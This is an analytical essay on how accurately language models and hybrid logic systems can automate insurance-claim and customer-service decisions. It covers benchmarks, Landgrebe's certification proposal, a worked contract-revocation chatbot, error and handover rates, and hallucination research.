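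This estimate assumes that the network is trained from scratch, whereas developers now usually adapt a general model. In *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Gómez and Sánchez (2026) tested two such models, without further training, on 2,400 synthetic Spanish invoices. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of available values that the model finds. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 78% with no example invoices. With three examples in its instructions, it scored 97.6% on layouts not among the examples. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) gives one to five as the typical number of examples for this method.

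The same experiment supports part of the 2019 critique. An older statistical method, trained on invoices from the same collection, got 92% of its values right on familiar layouts but only 67% on a new one, which is the weakness Landgrebe and Smith had warned of. Gemini got 95% right on layouts unlike its examples, so general models have largely overcome this weakness, at least for invoices.

But reading an invoice is only the first step in checking it. Even Gemini's best result leaves about two wrong values on an invoice with 57 fields, far above an error rate of 0.3%. The smaller model, Mistral-small, also tended to fill in fields that the invoice did not contain, whereas a robust system would report that it had found nothing. Both models are now old, and newer ones probably do better.

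Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, studied a task closer to handling a repair claim. They adapted an 8-billion-parameter model to millions of past warranty claims, a number a large insurer could realistically have, so that it could recommend a repair from the customer's complaint and the cause of the fault. In about 80% of the cases they evaluated, its recommendation was nearly identical to the recorded one, and it clearly outperformed general models without this training. They also limited the model to this one step and left the financial modelling to other software, partly because a single model for everything would be hard to validate.

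The most direct evidence on complete claims is *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test with 3,780 synthetic motor, property and health claims. Six language models correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48% to 73%. Human experts scored about 96% to 97% on decisions and amounts in a sample of the same cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the experts had the texts of the rules while the models decided on payment without them. Also, none of the six is among today's strongest models.

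*InsClaimBench* also shows how small errors accumulate. It breaks each claim into about 23 simple true-or-false questions, such as whether a particular exclusion applies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 95.5% of these correctly, but got every answer right in only 37% of claims. If its errors were independent, that figure would be about 35% (0.955²³). A hybrid system could use fixed formulas to calculate the decision from the model's answers, just as the benchmark calculates the correct decisions. This would have prevented the 5% of cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly but still made the wrong decision. It would not correct wrong answers, although many of them did not affect the decision.

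So Landgrebe and Smith were wrong to treat the supply of bills as a decisive obstacle, or at least their argument no longer holds now that general models exist. Their demand for exactness has held up better. None of these studies shows a language model checking whole claims nearly as accurately as Landgrebe and Smith report for car glass, though none tested car-glass bills, which are much more uniform than the claims in *InsClaimBench*.

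### Beyond car glass

No later measurement of the carexpert system appears to exist. The closest thing to outside endorsement is an investment by Patrizia, a real-estate investment company. According to Estates Gazette's *Patrizia acquires stake in AI company*, Patrizia had already decided to use Cognotekt's technology for its own data management when it bought a stake in the firm. Both that article and IREI Newsline's *PATRIZIA, Cognotekt and EVANA to build cutting-edge industry platform* describe the method as more accurate than common AI solutions, in wording so similar that it probably comes from a press release. The investment suggests that a customer found the technology useful for sorting documents and extracting data, but it doesn't show how accurately the system decides claims.

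Other German insurers have automated claims with newer tools. Microsoft reports that DOMCURA, which built its system on Microsoft's AI platform, can pay "qualified" claims in about 10 minutes and has halved its operational costs. This is a supplier's account of its own customer and, as with carexpert's handovers, the speed applies only to claims that the system accepts.

Landgrebe and Smith also propose medical uses. A cardiologist's bill for a coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, could go through the same six steps, with the patient's age, sex and diagnosis replacing the car model. Their list of requirements also proposes deriving the necessary actions from a discharge summary. In one version of the paper, they state that dental clinics and a leading academic hospital already use the application, but the performance figures all come from car glass. Medical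 claims may be considerably harder. In *InsClaimBench*, all six models did worst on medical claims, getting 65% to 74% of payment decisions right. One model got 87% right on motor claims but 70% on medical ones.

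## Testing, certifying and supervising the system

An insurer that extends the car-glass method to medical bills needs evidence about the new system that the old system's results cannot provide. *Certifiable AI*, which Landgrebe wrote without Smith, proposes that developers specify and test each AI system until it can be certified, as aircraft and medical devices are.

### Explaining a model and interpreting it

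Many researchers hope to make AI safer by making it explainable. Landgrebe thinks large neural networks can't be explained, and that researchers have redefined "explanation" to mean something weaker. For Landgrebe, explaining a model means knowing what causes it to produce a certain output from a certain input. Maxwell's equations explain electromagnetic fields in this way, with a handful of variables. Interpreting a model only means giving its users an account they find meaningful, as a sermon interprets a biblical text for a congregation. People can understand models with very few variables, but a large network has billions of parameters, so people can at best interpret it.

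One method of interpretation fits a simple equation to the network's behaviour around a single input. The equation shows how much each feature matters there, but may be wrong for a somewhat different input. Another method produces a heatmap of the parts of an image that contributed most to the answer. Landgrebe describes a study in which heatmaps showed that a network recognised horses by notes printed on the pictures. The network also classified cars as horses when their pictures had the same notes.

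Landgrebe grants that such methods can help people understand a network's limitations, but calls them useless for technical systems and asks who would want a pacemaker whose operations are "merely interpreted". The horse example suggests they are more useful than that. A test on further pictures from the same collection could easily have missed the fault, because those pictures would have contained the notes too. Interpretation can help testers decide what to test, though it can't replace testing.

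Landgrebe prefers certification because engineers already use it for things they only partly understand. They can model many parts of a jet aircraft very well, but according to Landgrebe they cannot model exactly how lift works. So they specify the aircraft, test it, and set the conditions under which it may take off, fly and land. Within those conditions, jets are the safest means of travel.

The comparison with aircraft is a good argument for testing but a weaker one for logic. If engineers can certify a wing without an exact model of lift, they could perhaps certify a purely statistical model that passes its tests. A chatbot is harder to certify because customers may write differently next year, whereas air will behave the same way.

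### From requirements to a chain of components

The procedure starts with written requirements under seven headings, which Landgrebe bases loosely on ISO 25010, a software quality standard. The right-hand column gives invented examples for a chatbot that handles requests to an electricity company.

| Heading | Example of a requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Behaviour | Revoke a contract only if the customer requests it |
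| Security | Let nobody revoke another customer's contract |
| Reliability | Recover from a crash without losing or repeating a request |
| Usability | Let customers reach a person at any point |
| Efficiency | Respond within two seconds |
| Maintainability | Let staff add a tariff without rebuilding the system |
| Portability | Run on the company's next computer system |

The designers then split the human activity into steps. For a robot that joins two small, delicate parts, the first step might be perceiving the parts and the next a movement. Each step gets its own component, which may be a neural network, a set of rules, a differential equation or a theorem prover:

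input → T₁ → f₁ → … → Tₙ → output

Each component takes the output of the previous one as its input. A T returns a list of numbers and an f returns a single number. Developers train and test the components on separate portions of the data, then evaluate the whole chain on held-out examples.

The chain should end with a component that uses prior knowledge, by which Landgrebe means statements that people know to be true under given conditions, such as Newton's laws. Landgrebe claims that the result will then be "deterministic, testable, and reliable" even if earlier components are statistical. A doctor could explain to a patient how such a system works, but the patient will probably want to know why it found a tumour in the scan, and a learned component may have made that finding. Landgrebe concedes that the transparency covers the final result but not every intermediate step.

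One reviewer, whose comments the journal published with Landgrebe's replies, thought the paper "slightly ungenerous" to companies that already test their neural networks extensively, and asked how the proposal differed from other attempts to add prior knowledge to AI. Landgrebe added a section on those attempts, conceding that purely statistical models are much more flexible than hybrids and that the choice depends on the requirements. The paper does not propose a certifying body or a maximum error rate, so a regulator would still have to decide what a system must achieve to pass.

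### A chatbot that revokes contracts

Landgrebe's worked example is the electricity company's chatbot. It has to recognise when a customer wants to revoke a recently signed contract, and its ontology contains a target formula for such requests. The formula has four parts, all of which must hold:

| Part of the formula | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| electroRequest(V) | The verb V expresses a request |
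| reRevocation(P) | The noun P means revocation |
| verb(V, S), or else you(O) and verb(V, S, O) | V has a subject S, and may also have "you" as its object O |
| mod(R, P, V) | A preposition R links P to V |

Two rules supply the synonyms:

(request(X) ∨ ask(X) ∨ solicit(X) ∨ arrogate(X) ∨ demand(X)) → electroRequest(X)

(withdrawal(X) ∨ suspension(X) ∨ revocation(X) ∨ annulment(X) ∨ abrogation(X)) → reRevocation(X)

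Suppose a customer writes, "I ask you for a revocation of my contract."

1. The first components, some of them statistical, translate the sentence into ask(v), revocation(p), you(o), verb(v, s, o) and mod(for, p, v).
2. The theorem prover derives electroRequest(v) from ask(v), and reRevocation(p) from revocation(p).
3. Every part of the target formula now holds, so the prover derives the target.
4. A rules engine, which applies if-then rules, finds the action that belongs to this target and revokes the contract.

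If the customer complains about a noisy meter instead, the prover derives no target and the rules engine passes the message to a person. A working chatbot would need several formulas for each kind of request. Landgrebe's sample sentence, "I hereby request a contract revocation", does not quite fit this formula because it has no preposition.

The logical steps limit the chatbot to the actions on the company's list, so it cannot invent a discount, and they let staff trace each action back to the rules. Landgrebe also expects certification to keep out prejudices that models pick up from their training text. It would stop the chatbot from writing abuse like the messages Microsoft's chatbot Tay wrote in 2016. But the translation step might still work less well for customers who write in a second language, and more of them would then have to wait for a person.

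The rules can also be wrong, even when the prover works perfectly. Under the second rule, a suspension is a revocation, so a customer who asked for a suspension during six months abroad would lose the contract.

### A lost "never"

According to Landgrebe, the system is reliable "so long as the translations" into logic are correct. Suppose a customer writes, "I never asked for a revocation," and the translation loses the "never". It then consists of ask(v), revocation(p), verb(v, s) and mod(for, p, v). The target follows, so the chatbot revokes the contract of someone who was objecting to a revocation. It doesn't pass the message to a person, because it does that only when no target follows.

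A translation may keep the word "never" and still fail. Landgrebe's formulas describe grammar, so a translator might record "never" as one more modifier, mod(never, v). The target would still follow, because in standard logic adding a premise doesn't cancel a conclusion. To prevent this, the translation has to negate the request itself. Similarly, "I will ask for a revocation if you raise the price" matches the target unless the formulas represent the "if".

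The final steps catch some errors. Suppose the system mistranslates 200 of 10,000 messages, and 20 of those 200 match a target. The other 180 go to people, and the chatbot takes 20 wrong actions instead of a possible 200. But if the translation drops a "never", the result still contains all the words the target requires, so this error is more likely than most to get through. The logical steps make the chatbot's response to a formula predictable, but Landgrebe claims more than this for the system as a whole.

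### What to measure

The error rate on accepted cases is the number of wrong actions divided by the number of actions the system takes on its own. The handover rate is the share of all cases that the system passes to people. The car-glass results did not include this figure. If the chatbot in the illustration acts on 6,000 of its 10,000 messages, its error rate on accepted cases is 20/6,000, or 0.33%, and its handover rate is 40%. A buyer needs both figures because a system can avoid all errors by handing over every case.

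If testers check n randomly chosen accepted cases and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below 0.3%, they need about 1,000 cases without an error. Even then, the sample may not include anyone who "never asked", so testers should also write pairs of messages that differ only in a negation, a tense or an "if", and check that the chatbot acts on the right one.

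Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, includes a similar check in its Decision Index, which measures how well models make bounded decisions. A model gets no points for a question if its preferred answer changes when testers reword or negate the question. On most of the other tests, the score per question is 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²), where p is the probability the model gives its answer and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer earns 37.5 points at 50% confidence but only 9.5 at 90%. This scoring rewards models whose confidence helps a company decide which cases to send elsewhere.

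Testers should then repeat the measurements on changed input. For the chatbot, they could use messages about a new tariff, or the longer, angrier messages that follow a price rise. If the handover rate rises while the error rate stays level, the system is detecting the messages it cannot process. If the error rate rises and the handover rate doesn't, the system is failing to detect them.

### Does hallucination rule out automation?

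Landgrebe is more pessimistic about language models. In November 2025 he gave a lecture in Smith's course, "Why machines will never stop hallucinating". According to its abstract on NCOR Wiki, it is impossible to ensure that language models do not hallucinate, and hallucination "prevents their usage for task automation".

The argument for the first claim draws on the theory of computation. Rice's theorem extends the result about the halting problem to any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that if a consistent formal system can do basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms, there are true statements the system cannot prove. *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024), which is on the lecture's reading list, concludes from such results that hallucinations cannot be eliminated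 by better designs, better data or fact-checking.

Even if this is right, the second claim does not follow. The theorems show that no method succeeds in every case, but not how often methods fail. The halting problem also affects the theorem prover in Landgrebe's own chatbot, but a time limit followed by a handover deals with it well enough. The mathematician Suzuki, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, argues that the theoretical inevitability of hallucinations cannot explain the problems people have in practice.

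The talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* presents a theorem that a model's hallucination rate is, apart from an error term, at least twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements as valid or invalid. The talk notes one exception, a model that always answers "I don't know" and so never hallucinates. In an office, "I don't know" means a handover, so a company can limit hallucination by accepting more handovers.

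Current models differ widely in this trade-off. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports, of the factual questions each model failed to answer correctly, the share on which it guessed instead of declining to answer. In October the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table converts these rates to shares of all questions, assuming that the firm's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This assumption fits the published figures for both Gemini models.

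| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answers the most questions correctly, but about a fifth of the answers it gives are wrong. Argon declines half the questions and is rarely wrong about the rest. Newer models do not necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed at a rate of 59% in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). These rates don't predict how often a model would misread a customer's message, because the test measures factual knowledge across many topics.

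If a model often makes confident errors, that is a good reason not to let it act alone where errors have serious consequences. An error rate above zero is not enough reason by itself, since people also make errors and companies still employ them. Models that hallucinate already complete some paid freelance projects to a professional standard.

The philosopher Floridi (2025) reaches a more practical conclusion from a similar starting point in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*. Floridi defines a system's certainty C as 1 minus its highest probability of error on any input, and its scope S as a measure of how varied its inputs and outputs are. Floridi conjectures that C × S can never exceed some constant, though this has not yet been proved. A system that accepts ordinary letters has a wide scope, so if the conjecture is true, a strict logical core cannot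 make the whole system certain.

Floridi nevertheless recommends hybrid systems with a verified core and learned outer parts. He also suggests that evaluators report coverage together with confidence and that regulators manage an admitted error rate. The definition of certainty is very demanding, since a chatbot that always misreads one sentence has a certainty of zero, however well it handles the rest. This standard makes sense for an insulin pump, but for contract revocations the average error rate is more informative.

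### Language models that translate for a solver

Language models can also do the translation in a design much like Landgrebe's. The model turns text into logic, and a solver, a program that checks whether formulas can be true together, does the reasoning. *CPUNeSy* (2026) traces this pattern to systems published in 2023, such as Logic-LM and LINC, and describes translation in a single attempt as brittle. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) applies the pattern to customer service. Its language model translates a company's policies and a chatbot's replies into formulas, and a solver checks whether the replies comply. This could catch a chatbot promising a refund that the policy excludes, but the check again depends on accurate translation.

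Clark and Katz (2026) address the translation gap in *FOL-Proof*. They note that language models drop or invert negations, and that adding a solver only moves the problem to the translation stage. Their program therefore works out the possible meanings of each sentence a second time, using a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand. A solver then looks for any situation in which the model's formula and one of these meanings would not both be true or both be false. If none is possible, the two are equivalent and the program certifies the translation. If it can't complete the search, it abstains.

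To test this, Clark and Katz made nearly 50,000 faulty formulas, each by changing one thing in a correct formula, such as adding or removing a negation. The program rejected them all. The best language model acting as a judge rejected only half of the hardest set. The program would probably catch the lost "never" if its grammar covered the sentence.

The system achieves this accuracy by handing over many cases. In one set of reasoning problems, using the first translation that a solver could process gave right answers to 76.5% of the problems and wrong answers to about 13%. When the researchers required a certificate for every sentence, the system made no errors but answered only 25.5% of the problems. On two other sets it answered 56.7% and 70.2%, again without error. The translations came from small, old models, and better models would raise these shares. But the program also abstained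 on 22% of the correct reference translations in the first set, and it covers only a controlled fragment of English, so it would probably abstain more often on real letters.

The program also made a few mistakes when judging the models' own translations. It certified translations in which sentences like "Some customers did not ask for a revocation" meant that no customer asked for one. The grammar allows this unusual reading, but grammar alone is not enough to establish what a customer meant.

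Other researchers try to improve the translation itself. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, use a formal checker to reward their model for correct translations during training and to filter its translations when it is in use. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) cites evidence that models translate much more reliably when their instructions prescribe a controlled vocabulary, which an ontology can provide.

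*Position* (2026) argues that a sound logical checker must make the final decision, because machine-learned judges accept too many wrong answers. This is easier in mathematics, where experts can examine the formal statement of a theorem once and leave the proof to the checker, whereas a chatbot needs a new formal translation for every message.

### Ontologies and people as safeguards

Smith is fairly cautious about ontologies as a remedy for the faults of language models. The course page on NCOR Wiki reproduces a list of the benefits of ontologies with added caveats: they make it possible to trace the reasoning behind "some" AI decisions, "help to" foster consistency, and bridge the gap between human understanding and machine processing "to some extent". The course also included a debate on the motion that knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of linked items, cannot prevent hallucinations,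 but this was not Smith's stated view.

NCOR's *Ontology for AI*, from a network of ontology researchers, states more confidently that ontologies can validate a model's output against established knowledge. They can do this only for knowledge that someone has recorded. A check against an ontology that lists last year's tariffs will reject a correct answer about this year's. The same page attributes the failure of the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s partly to the cost of maintaining them and the difficulty of updating them. A certified chatbot with hundreds of handwritten rules could have the same problems.

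The company also needs people to check cases that the chatbot did not hand over, because a wrong revocation looks like a success in its records. At an error rate of 0.33%, a random sample of 300 accepted cases would contain one error on average. Before taking an action that is hard to reverse, the chatbot could ask, "Do you want us to revoke your contract?" Most customers who had never asked for a revocation would say no.

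One session of Smith's course covered whether BFO will still work properly with a language model after a new release. A company can check this for its own system by rerunning all its tests on the new release before switching to it.
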